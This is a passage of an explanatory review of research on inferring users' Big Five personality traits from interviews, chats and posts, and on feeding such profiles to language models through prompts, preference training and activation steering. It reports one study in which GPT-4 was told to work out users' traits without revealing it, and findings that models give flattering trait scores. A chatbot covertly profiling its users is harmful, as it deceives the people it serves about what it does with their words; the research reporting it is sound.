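| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.40 |

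Prompting barely worked here, while fine-tuning appears to work very well for two of the traits. The result for extraversion fell from 0.39 to 0.17 between identical runs, which shows how much chance in training can matter. The openness result is also odd, because the small, older RoBERTa model detected some signal while the much larger GPT-4.1 mini detected none.

The 0.72 for conscientiousness is unlikely to be due entirely to a lucky draw of test participants, since the 95 per cent interval with 104 test cases runs from about 0.61 to 0.80. But measurement error in this short questionnaire would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.83, and correcting for that error raises the 0.72 to 0.86. It would be remarkable if a model could learn that much about someone's conscientiousness from at most fifteen minutes of talk, when friends and partners in the BFI-2 student sample averaged only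 0.56 across the traits.

One possible explanation is that the model partly learned which group each person belonged to. Zhu and colleagues did not suggest this explanation, which is inferred from the study's design. They pooled five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year students and adults from the community. Each study had its own interview questions. Firefighters talked about being firefighters, so a few sentences would be enough to identify their group. If the groups also differed in their average scores, a model could predict a person's score fairly well without learning anything else about that person.

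Suppose a model learned only the groups and gave everyone their group's average. Its correlation with individual scores would be the square root of the share of variance that lies between the groups. To reach 0.72 in this way, the groups would have to account for 52 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness. That is a lot, but the spread in this sample is unusually wide, with a standard deviation of 1.30 compared with 0.77 in the BFI-2's online sample. If the groups accounted for 52 per cent of the variance, the standard deviation within them would be about 0.90, which is much more ordinary. (A two-item scale also tends to have a wider spread than a twelve-item one, so this is only suggestive.)

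The training-size results fit this explanation. Using a smaller OpenAI embedding model, Zhu and colleagues got a correlation of 0.58 for conscientiousness from 82 training transcripts, but 0.48 from all 414. A model needs few examples to tell five kinds of interview apart, but it should need many to learn faint verbal signs of conscientiousness. If it were learning those signs, the correlation should have risen with more data. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the drop came from using one fixed penalty in the regression without tuning it, which could produce the same pattern.

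Group differences would also help explain the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini can surely recognise a firefighter, but without training it has no information about how firefighters in these studies scored. Correlations within each group would largely show how much the result depends on group differences, as would training on four groups and testing on the fifth. Until someone runs such a test, 0.72 is best treated as a result about this pooled sample. It is weak evidence of how well a model would distinguish two firefighters, or two users of the same app.

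### Why prompting does better elsewhere

Prompting worked much better for Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as did ratings by other people, short questionnaires that participants answer repeatedly in daily life, and machine-learning models built for the purpose. Ratings by other people usually correlate with self-reports at 0.30 to 0.55, so the models' correlations were probably well above any that GPT-5 mini achieved on the interviews. The inferred scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which suggests that they capture more than how a person tends to answer questionnaires.

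The researchers did not test the models against friends or family, as University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* notes. The popular claim that AI may know people better than their friends do, which opens the article, therefore relies on agreement figures from elsewhere. The comparison also uses self-reports as the standard, which favours a model that has just heard the person's private thoughts in their own words. The two samples together had a little over 160 people.

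Nearly the same method failed on the interviews, but a lack of text can't be the reason, since the interviews were long. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a follow-up, applied the same zero-shot approach to symptoms of mental illness using diary videos that averaged only 120 words. Zhu, Jin and Coifman tested the effect of length directly with GPT-4o mini. With 100 tokens of interview (a token is a word or part of one), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, they reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and using the full transcript did not improve them.

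Nor does the short questionnaire account for much of the gap. Correcting GPT-5 mini's 0.16 for measurement error raises it only to 0.19.

The topic seems more important. In the follow-up, participants described the most significant event of their day, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Several such entries show a person in different situations, some of them quite ordinary, whereas an interview about surviving an accident is mostly about the accident. Zhu and colleagues also point to the difference between free narratives and semi-structured interviews as a partial explanation.

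Pooling the groups may have made prompting look worse than it is, as well as making fine-tuning look better. Suppose a model prompted without fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.30 within each group, but its scores were unrelated to the differences between group averages. If those differences made up 52 per cent of the variance, its overall correlation would drop to about 0.21.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that content matters, because it compares writing tasks directly. Tasks designed to bring out a particular trait produced more information about that trait than generic tasks did, and the inferred scores agreed better with self-reports. Of the scoring methods, zero-shot prompting did worst and fine-tuning best, though all showed some validity. Models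 trained to predict direct ratings of the narratives themselves achieved an average correlation of 0.83. Models can evidently learn to judge what is in a text. The larger problem is that a text may contain only part of what its author would report on a questionnaire.

Marengo and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook. When they averaged scores over two years of posts, the correlations between GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores ranged from 0.58 (neuroticism) to 0.83 (extraversion). Yet the two models' combined scores correlated with self-reports at only 0.13 to 0.23. Both models' scores seem to reflect similar information in the posts, which was only loosely related to how the users saw themselves.

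High agreement between models also limits the benefit of combining them. Wright and colleagues got the best results by averaging across models. If k models each correlate with self-reports at r, and with one another at a, their average correlates with self-reports at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × a))

For extraversion, Marengo and colleagues' two models reached correlations of 0.21 and 0.22, and their predictions correlated at 0.83 with each other. The formula therefore gives 0.22 for their average, close to the observed 0.23. Averaging is worth doing, but it cannot add information that the text lacks. Seven models that each reached 0.40, with predictions that correlated at 0.70 with each other, would reach 0.46 together, and adding more like them could not raise that above 0.48.

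### A chatbot that asks, and one that answers

Peters and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions. In February 2024 they recruited 600 Americans, of whom 566 remained in the final sample, and had each exchange fifteen messages with GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, now several generations old). One version of the chatbot was told to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so. Another was told to get to know the user, as if meeting them for the first time. The third had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. After the chat, participants filled in the sixty-item BFI-2.

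Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between inferred scores and self-reports was 0.44 for the chatbot that probed for personality, 0.22 for the one that got acquainted with the user and 0.12 for the plain assistant. Telling half of the participants to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked made no significant difference.

For a profile that labels Mara "high" or "low" on each trait, a more useful number is the chance of putting her on the correct side of the median. Let x be a person's self-report and y the inferred score, both in standard deviations from their averages. If the two follow a joint bell curve, then

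y = r × x + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is noise unrelated to x. Plot everyone by x and e, and the cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any wedge equals its angle divided by the full circle. People with x above zero fill half of the plane. People with y above zero fill another half, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The two halves disagree in two wedges of that angle, and everywhere else the label is correct. This gives

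chance of the correct side = 0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

| GPT-4's role | Average r | Correct side, one trait | Correct side, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for personality | 0.44 | 65% | 11% |
| Getting acquainted | 0.22 | 57% | 6% |
| Helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 3% |

The last column assumes that errors on different traits are independent. They probably aren't entirely, so the true figures may differ somewhat. Even so, a system that sorts users into 32 types from a probing conversation would put most of them in the wrong type.

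People far from the average are only slightly easier to place on the correct side of it. Mara's extraversion, for example, is 0.91 standard deviations below average. Her inferred score has a 67 per cent chance of falling on the introverted side with a correlation of 0.44, and a 54 per cent chance with the plain assistant's 0.12. A correlation of 0.44 also means that the inferred score reduces the uncertainty about a person's self-report by about 10 per cent. The standard deviation of extraversion is 0.80 in the norm group and would still be 0.72 among people with the same inferred score.

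Results varied considerably by trait. With the probing chatbot, neuroticism reached 0.64 when people used it freely and 0.46 when they were making conversation, while agreeableness rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Conscientiousness, which had the best result in the interview study, was among the weaker traits here, at 0.33 and 0.38. Each figure comes from roughly a hundred people, so any ranking of the traits by ease of inference is uncertain.

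Participants found the probing chatbot about as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting acquainted with them, and more humanlike than the plain assistant. Peters and colleagues also looked for differences in accuracy by gender, age, race, education and income. Two of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant, both involving income, but chance alone would produce one or two. They acknowledge that the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences.

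A chatbot can also question people openly. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold twenty short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, and then fill in a fifty-item questionnaire. The chats started from questions such as where the person would like to travel, or whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model call scored each person's twenty transcripts together. The correlations between these scores and the questionnaire scores were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

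Those figures resemble the ones for GPT-4's probing conversations, but a sample of 33 people is too small to estimate them precisely. The 95 per cent interval for extraversion runs from about 0.30 to 0.77, and for agreeableness from 0.04 to 0.64. Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, which is too strong. They found no significant difference between the average scores, but with so few people a test can easily miss a real one. Equal averages also wouldn't show that individuals got the right scores, because swapping two people's scores leaves the average unchanged.

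The participants rated the chat-based and questionnaire scores as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. Since the two sets of scores correlated only moderately, these ratings are probably lenient. Everyone did the chats before the questionnaire, so twenty conversations about their habits may have influenced their answers.

A user who is willing to be assessed could fill in a fifty-item questionnaire instead of having guided conversations. Twenty chats of up to ten messages each can take far longer, and they are meant to reproduce the questionnaire's scores. Guided conversation makes most sense for people who dislike questionnaires or can't easily use rating scales.

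### Scores from ordinary use

Most people talk to an assistant to get help with something like a spreadsheet or a letter, not to have their personality assessed, and the correlation of 0.12 for the plain assistant suggests that such conversations reveal little. But Peters and colleagues' participants had only fifteen messages and no particular need for help. The researchers suggest that people with real problems might disclose more. A real user may also have years of conversations.

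For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people, or about 93 per person. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the small model that Zhu and colleagues used with LoRA, to sort users into three classes on each trait. Accuracy was better than random in multiple cases. They highlight extraversion, where accuracy improved by 44 per cent relative to the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection.

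That 44 per cent improvement is relative to the baseline, not a gain of 44 percentage points. If the three classes are equally common, random guessing is right 33 per cent of the time. Improving on that by 44 per cent gives an accuracy of 48 per cent, a gain of about 15 points.

If the three classes are again assumed to be equal in size, an inferred score with a correlation of 0.12 would put about 37 per cent of people in the correct class. Reaching 48 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.47. So for this trait and this kind of chat, ordinary use may reveal roughly as much as GPT-4's deliberate probing did. However, this is a favourable case picked from five traits and several kinds of interaction, and the highest of many noisy results would usually be lower if the test were repeated.

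Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the highest accuracy for any trait was 61 per cent. How good that is depends on the class sizes. If half of the users were classed as medium, a program that always answered "medium" would be right 50 per cent of the time. The models did best on agreeableness and emotional stability (low neuroticism) and poorly on conscientiousness, which is another reason to doubt that the 0.72 for conscientiousness in interviews would hold for chats. Longer chat histories gave better results.

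The topic of a user's messages probably matters as much as their length. Someone who discusses a quarrel with a sister gives a model evidence about agreeableness and neuroticism, while someone who pastes in spreadsheet error messages gives it almost none. So two users with equally long histories may have profiles of very different quality. A single average accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a careful system would store an uncertainty estimate with each score.

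*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tests how much these errors matter by comparing systems given the user's trait with systems that had to infer it from the conversation. Two other models, GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4, rated how well each system adapted on a scale from 1 to 5. Systems given the trait scored 1.18 points higher than a neutral system, while those that inferred it scored 0.47 points higher, about 40 per cent of that gain. For extraverted and neurotic users, inference achieved most of the gain. These traits tend to show in energetic or worried messages, so a system can respond to them without estimating the person's whole profile well.

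### Flattering scores and missing evidence

Correlation with self-reports does not detect errors that shift every user's score by the same amount. If a model rated every user one point too high on agreeableness, the correlation would be unchanged, but an assistant given these scores would treat its user as more agreeable than they are.

Several studies suggest that models tend to give people desirable scores. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which GPT-3 often predicted high openness and low neuroticism. In an experiment described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), ten people and six chatbots judged written self-descriptions. The chatbots rated the human authors higher than the human judges did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. Zhu, Jin and Coifman found the same tendency in interviews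 with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. About 100 of the 518 participants were in the "high" range for agreeableness or conscientiousness by their own answers, and the models put nearly 300 more there.

Preference training could plausibly cause this, since it rewards polite and generous replies. But part of the gap in the interview study may come from the self-reports. Participants averaged 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.68 and 3.43 in the BFI-2's online sample. A model that gave them fairly typical scores would therefore seem to flatter them.

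A bias towards high scores would produce the same errors as a bias towards desirable scores for four of the traits, but opposite errors for neuroticism, where a low score is the desirable one. Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each trait was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. When they added detailed descriptions of the traits to the prompt, the models became more likely to say that a trait was present. This looks more like a tendency to find whatever the prompt mentions than a bias towards desirable scores. None of the models was consistently reliable with either prompt.

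Other results don't fit a simple bias towards socially desirable scores. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro underestimated the agreeableness and conscientiousness of the Facebook users in Marengo and colleagues' study and overestimated their extraversion. In Peters and colleagues' study, GPT-4 underestimated all five traits on the 1-to-5 scale, by about 0.4 points for openness, 0.8 for agreeableness, 1.0 for conscientiousness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. Only the neuroticism error makes the user look better. If the participants resembled the BFI-2's online sample, whose average neuroticism was 3.07, GPT-4's average neuroticism rating was about 1.5, close to the bottom of the scale.

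A likely reason is that GPT-4 treated missing evidence as evidence of a low score. A very anxious person might ask for a pasta recipe without sounding anxious. Facebook posts may also lack evidence of some traits, since people post about parties more often than about filing their taxes on time. If so, the direction of the error depends on the kind of text and on how a model scores a trait when the text has no evidence of it. A correction that works for diaries could then make scores from chat logs worse.

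Developers can correct inferred scores if they have questionnaire answers from a sample of their own users. They first measure the average and the spread of the inferred scores, then convert each one to the questionnaire's scale:

calibrated score = average self-report + r × SD of self-reports × z

Here z is how many standard deviations the inferred score is above or below the average inferred score. The formula removes any flattery that is the same for every user and moves uncertain scores towards the average. Suppose a model places Mara one standard deviation below the average user on extraversion, and its scores correlate with self-reports at 0.44. With the norm group's average of 3.23 and standard deviation of 0.80, her calibrated score is 3.23 − 0.44 × 0.80 = 2.88. At a correlation of 0.12, it would be 3.13. Her own answers gave 2.50. A calibrated profile from ordinary chats would therefore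 describe nearly everyone as close to average, giving an assistant little reason to plan Mara's Saturday differently from Tom's.

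## How a trait profile is fed to a language model

To make Mara's trait profile affect the model's answers, a developer can write the profile into the prompt, train the model on answers that suit different profiles, or shift the model's activations as it generates them. These methods differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require.

### Writing the profile into the prompt

A prompt can state the profile as numbers ("extraversion 0.38") or in words ("fairly introverted"). It can also include stored preferences that fit the user's traits. Prompting needs no training and works with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose weights are secret, but the model has to process the extra text with every request.

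The form of the profile affects how well a model predicts a person's answers. Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o either a person's 120 raw questionnaire answers or a prose portrait that another model had written from such answers. GPT-4o then had to predict how the person would answer further questions from the same kind of questionnaire. Its predictions were off by 0.88 points on a five-point scale with the raw answers, and by 1.54 with the portrait. This is probably because a portrait can exaggerate the answers it is based on. One portrait called a person "a social butterfly" when they had rated "make friends easily" as only moderately accurate.

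Shorter text can still work well if it keeps the information the task needs. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that takes a general description of a user's preferences and rewrites it for each task. The rewritten profiles used 22.8 per cent of the original tokens and improved results in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model. The average gain across all 39 was 3.8 points. The best form depended on both the task and the model, so a developer can't assume one wording will work everywhere.

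Small models have more trouble using a profile. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train a model with 3 billion parameters to build up a readable list of a user's attributes during a conversation and answer accordingly. The trained model scored 73 for fitting its answers to the user, compared with 52 for the best prompting method on the same model and 76 for GPT-4o-mini with prompting alone. This suggests that much of the benefit of training comes from teaching a small model to do what a more capable one can already do from a prompt.

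### A recommender that makes its own five numbers

PerFairX, Sah's test of film and music recommendations, also uses prompts, but its trait profiles come from viewing and listening records instead of questionnaires. For example, science fiction and documentaries count towards openness, and romance towards agreeableness. The profiles also take into account how widely a user's ratings vary and how diverse their choices are.

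These numbers are better described as a summary of taste than as a measure of personality. Personality probably influences taste, but a genre score that correlated with a trait at 0.3 would put only about 60 per cent of users on the correct side of the median. A correlation of 0.3 is the top of the usual range for a single trait and a life outcome. Sah has no self-reports to check the scores against, so their validity is unknown. Converting taste into trait scores also discards useful information, because a system that knows someone watches documentaries can recommend documentaries directly.

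The test of whether personality prompts work is also partly circular. Sah uses the genres of the recommended items to convert them into a five-number vector, then computes its cosine similarity with the user's vector, which also came largely from genres. A high score may therefore mean only that the user got familiar genres. Cosine similarity also tends to be high when all the numbers are positive. Mara's vector is [0.81, 0.69, 0.38, 0.63, 0.56]. If Tom, who wants a very different Saturday, had the vector [0.30, 0.80, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40], the similarity between them would still be 0.87.

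With a personality prompt, DeepSeek's similarity score for films rose from 0.28 to 0.85, while ChatGPT's barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. A second measure, which counts recommended genres linked to the user's traits, fell for both models. The sample prompt also makes it hard to attribute DeepSeek's gain to personality, because its second half directly requests a kind of film: "I am an introverted movie lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories."

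Sah reports that personality prompts made recommendations less fair. One measure of fairness is the gap between demographic groups in the chance of being recommended an item, where 0 means no gap. For films, this gap rose from 0.24 to 0.73 with DeepSeek and from 0.68 to 0.83 with ChatGPT. Recommendations within each list also became more varied.

Such a trade-off is plausible. For an agreeable, introverted and emotionally sensitive user, the models suggested *The Notebook* and *Little Women*, which could easily reflect a stereotype about women. But the experiment used only five user profiles for films and five for music, far too few to compare groups by gender, age and occupation. ChatGPT's gap of 0.68 under the neutral prompt is concerning because that prompt asked for popular films for a general audience and contained nothing about the user. Sah also notes that real differences in taste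 can look like discrimination in fairness tests. If two groups differ in their average traits, any system that adapts to traits will treat them differently on average.

### Training on chosen and rejected answers

Training changes the model's weights so that it responds to profiles more reliably. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". It minimises

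loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, given the request and the user's profile, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.3, the loss falls to 0.51.

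Getting enough pairs for each person is difficult, so Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *GRAVITY*, generate them from a profile instead of asking the user. They tested this on book descriptions for 400 Amazon reviewers from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. Each profile contains the person's age group, gender, country, favourite genres, values and Big Five traits. A small classifier labels each trait high or low from the person's reviews. GPT-4o reads the same reviews and judges whether the person would support each of 150 statements about values and culture, most based on the World Values Survey.

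The system then labels pairs of answers to match the user's profile. For the traits, it draws 300 questions from two existing collections. Each question has one answer typical of people high in a trait and one typical of people low in it. One question is about how to spend time at a country fair. The high-openness answer is to talk to the artists at their booths, and the low-openness answer is to go to the best-rated food stalls. For a user high in openness, the system labels the first answer "chosen". Similar pairs for interests and values bring the total to about 1,000 pairs per user. All 400 users share one model, and its prompt still includes the user's profile. Training took about eleven hours on two graphics cards.

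GPT-4o, playing each user based on their reviews, chose the personalised descriptions over the originals 82.5 per cent of the time. It chose rewrites made with no information about the user 63.5 per cent of the time, so part of the 82.5 per cent result comes from livelier writing. Descriptions from a model trained with DPO on pairs based only on age, gender and country won 79.0 per cent of the time. The richer profile therefore added 3.5 points overall, with a gain of almost 12 points in Japan and a loss of nearly 3 in Brazil.

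Dey and colleagues also recruited 120 people, measured their traits with a twenty-item questionnaire, and had each person rank three descriptions of each of ten books. Participants ranked GRAVITY's description first 61 per cent of the time, one written by prompting the model with a summary of the user 31 per cent, and the original 8 per cent. This is good evidence that people liked GRAVITY's descriptions. However, the participants did not see the demographic version, so their rankings can't show how much the traits contributed.

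Dey and colleagues estimated how much each part of the profile contributed by removing that part's training pairs and measuring how far the preference over the original descriptions fell.

| Training pairs removed | Fall in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Interests | 10.3 |
| Values and beliefs | 8.9 |
| All five traits | 8.5 |
| Extraversion only | 6.0 |
| Openness only | 5.5 |
| Conscientiousness only | 2.4 |
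| Agreeableness only | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism only | 1.0 (not significant) |

The 8.5-point loss may partly reflect a smaller training set rather than the missing traits, because removing the trait pairs cuts the set by nearly a third. The losses from removing each of the five traits separately add up to 16 points, almost twice the loss from removing them all together, so they can't be read as each trait's share of the total. Dey and colleagues describe removing training pairs, not removing the trait labels from the prompt. They name GPT-4o as the judge but start from 86.7 per cent, the result from the human participants, so it is unclear whose preferences the figures describe.

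A better test would keep the number of pairs the same and give some users another person's trait labels. The training method also had a large effect. With the same data, supervised fine-tuning reached 72.6 per cent, about ten points below DPO.

### Shifting the model's activations

Zhu, Weng and colleagues change neither the prompt nor the weights. They built a dataset called PAPI from the questionnaire answers of 325,505 volunteers. Of these, 307,313 answered long Big Five questionnaires online between 1998 and 2019. Their average age was 25, and 60 per cent were female. The other 18,192 answered 27 questions on the Dark Triad, three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy.

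The researchers chose test cases by sorting each group into 300 clusters of people with similar answers and taking the person nearest the centre of each. For the Big Five, the model gets a person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire and predicts their answers to a 300-item one. For the Dark Triad, it gets 18 answers and predicts the other nine. The score is the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite ends of the scale).

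The Personality Activation Search method works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. It has four steps for each person.

1. It presents each questionnaire statement to the model with the answer "Yes" and the answer "No", and records the activations of every head.
2. For each head, it trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on 60 per cent of these recordings. The probe learns a direction in the head's activations that separates answers that fit the person from answers that don't. The remaining 40 per cent test how well it does so.
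3. It keeps the heads with the most accurate probes. Twenty-four heads worked best, and using 48 made the results worse.
4. Whenever the model writes, it adds a shift along each direction:

new activation = old activation + α × σ

Here σ is the head's direction, scaled to a standard length, and α sets the strength of the shift. The method tries values of α between 0 and 10 and keeps the one that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

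The system stores only about 1,000 numbers per person. In the researchers' tests, DPO took 3.8 times as long as the personality method and needed about six times as much memory. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, took 4.9 times as long. The personality method needs access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it on a commercial model they reach only through its public interface.

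The table averages the reported results over the five Big Five traits and over the three Dark Triad traits. Lower numbers are better.

| Model and method | Big Five | Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, raw answers in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, prose portrait in the prompt | 1.54 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, raw answers in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, Personalized Soups | 1.00 | 1.56 |
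| Llama 3 8B, activation search | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw answers in the prompt | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3 70B, activation search | 0.95 | 1.49 |

Activation search clearly beat the alternatives on the small Llama model. In the figures Zhu, Weng and colleagues report, GPT-4o with the raw answers in its prompt did as well as activation search on the Big Five and much better on the Dark Triad, although they write that activation search outperformed it. GPT-4o refused about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers excluded these, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. The advantage of activation search over a prompt was also smaller for the 70B model than for the 8B one. All these models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better at using a long list of answers.

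The errors are large. If people used the five options equally often, a program that always chose the middle one would be off by 1.2 points on average. The prose portraits and DPO did worse than that on the Big Five. The training data may have hurt DPO's results, since it paired each answer with its opposite and left out the middle option, which has no opposite. Supervised fine-tuning of the 8B model had an average error of 0.98 points.

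Most of these methods use far more than a five-number profile. The exception in the table is Personalized Soups, which trains one version of the model for the high end of each Big Five trait and another for the low end, then blends them in proportions set by the person's trait scores. It scored 1.00 (lower is better), compared with 1.19 for the same small model with all 120 answers in its prompt. So five numbers can retain much of the useful information if a model is trained to use them.

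### Answering like the user and answering for the user

PAPI rewards a model for giving the same answers as the user, which is useful when the model has to write an email in Mara's voice or predict how she would fill in a survey. But an assistant usually has to give the answer Mara would prefer, which may be nothing like the one she would write. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) defines the aim of personalised alignment as making the answer that a particular person prefers more probable, given the request and the information the model has about them.

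One of the questions in GRAVITY's training data comes from someone who is about to perform at a community event and is getting more and more nervous. The answer typical of high neuroticism is to prepare escape strategies in case it becomes too much, while the answer typical of low neuroticism is to focus on the excitement and see the event as a chance to grow. For an anxious user, GRAVITY labels the escape plan "chosen". Some anxious people would find a way out reassuring, but many ask for help because they want a calmer view than their own. The trait label alone isn't enough to tell which reply this user wants.

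Agreeableness raises the same problem. In another pair, someone offers help to an acquaintance who looks lost, and the low-agreeableness answer demands to be left alone. Training on such pairs makes a model ruder to disagreeable users, who may well dislike rudeness from an assistant even if they are quick to snap at others.

Imitating a user's personality can make a model's answers less accurate, and even careless users want correct answers. Zhu, Weng and colleagues used activation shifts to make the 8B model more or less conscientious and tested it on reasoning problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the unchanged model got 73.5 per cent right, compared with 74.2 per cent for the more conscientious setting and 72.8 per cent for the less conscientious one. On questions about dates, the two settings differed by 3.5 points. These effects are small.

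Sometimes the two aims coincide. One participant in the GRAVITY study, a man in India with high neuroticism and low extraversion, highlighted a passage about a character alone in a dim flat who feels the walls closing in. He liked it because he might respond similarly. People often enjoy recognising themselves in fiction, so book descriptions are a favourable test for a method that learns how the user would behave. Results from them provide little evidence of how well the method would handle requests for advice.

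Zhu, Weng and colleagues directly tested whether users prefer a model matched to their personality. Three people with postgraduate training filled in the 120-item questionnaire, and the researchers shifted the 70B model's activations to match each person. The three participants then compared the matched model's answers to 300 general questions with those of the unmodified model, without knowing which was which. The matched model won 38 per cent of comparisons, lost 31 per cent and tied the rest. A model matched to the reverse of their questionnaire answers won 29 per cent and lost 38 per cent.

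The researchers ask whether such an assistant is a good one and answer "Certainly", which is far too confident given three evaluators and a lead of seven points. The reversed model is also a poor control. If these evaluators were conscientious, as people with postgraduate training may well be, reversing their answers would have produced a careless assistant that most people would dislike. A model matched to a different real person would be a fairer control.

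### More dimensions, or dimensions without names

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes users on 90 dimensions. Its dataset, AlignX, combines the Big Five with psychological needs such as order and autonomy, qualities of an answer such as honesty and complexity, and interests such as cars and weddings. Each dimension can only be positive, negative or neutral.

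AlignX has 1.3 million examples, most of them built from Reddit. Li and colleagues took two replies to the same post, had a model label both on the 90 dimensions, and marked one as preferred. They then created an imaginary user from other comments whose labels were similar to the preferred reply's. The dataset therefore assumes that people prefer replies resembling the comments they write, which again confuses imitating a user with responding to one. In one example, a parent asks for advice about a daughter with learning difficulties. For a user low in agreeableness, the preferred reply is a curt instruction to get professional help and stop expecting miracles from strangers.

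One of Li and colleagues' two trained models first infers the user's settings on the 90 dimensions from what it knows about them, then uses those settings to answer. It favoured the preferred reply in 71 per cent of test cases when it had to infer the settings, and in 91 per cent when it was given the "true" ones. Random choice would score 50 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences is the main bottleneck, which fits the weak results for inferring traits from ordinary chats. But they obtained the "true" settings by comparing the same two replies that the model then had to rank, so the settings revealed part of the answer.

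Their other model reads the user's information directly, without converting it. On PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, it was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the model that used the 90 dimensions. Even 90 named dimensions seem to leave out things that matter to real users. They do make the model easier to redirect, though. When Li and colleagues reversed a user's preferences in their own test set, the model with named dimensions changed its ranking in 51 per cent of cases and the direct one in 37 per cent. (These last two figures come from versions trained on 7 per cent of the data.)

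Other systems don't use trait names. *Personalize Your LLM* (2025) describes a method that generates synthetic preferences from a user's history and uses them to find unlabelled directions for shifting the model's activations. Data pooled from a group of users worked better than each person's own data, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from learning what suits the task or the group rather than the individual. The pooled directions can also be used for someone with no history.

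Vectors learned from text can also capture unwanted subject matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* that a person's past writing mixes style with subject matter. A vector learned from Mara's emails about printmaking might make the model write about ink when she wanted only her usual brisk tone.

### What five named traits offer and what they give up

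Trait scores need little data, so a new user can answer a short questionnaire and get some personalisation in the first conversation, on any subject. A system that learns from behaviour must first collect enough of it. Li and colleagues' model with named dimensions, for example, reached only 59 per cent accuracy with sixteen past comparisons from a user.

Asking the right questions can shorten that wait. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tests a method that asks users to compare possible answers. On one benchmark, its win rate rose from 52 per cent with no questions to 85 per cent after about five and 95 per cent after about seventeen. On another, it needed 34 questions to reach 86 per cent. On the first benchmark, this is much less work than a sixty-item questionnaire, and the questions are about the answers the user wants. The main advantage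 of traits is then that they apply across topics, whereas a user's choices between holiday plans may be little help in predicting how they want to learn Spanish.

Named traits are also readable. Mara can see that the system classes her as an introvert and object, which she can't do with 1,000 activation values. But changing a trait score is an imprecise way to fix a specific mistake. If the assistant keeps suggesting quiet museums because of her 0.38 for extraversion, raising the score might lead it to suggest street parties when she only wanted fewer museums. A note that she dislikes museums is just as readable and fixes the problem directly.

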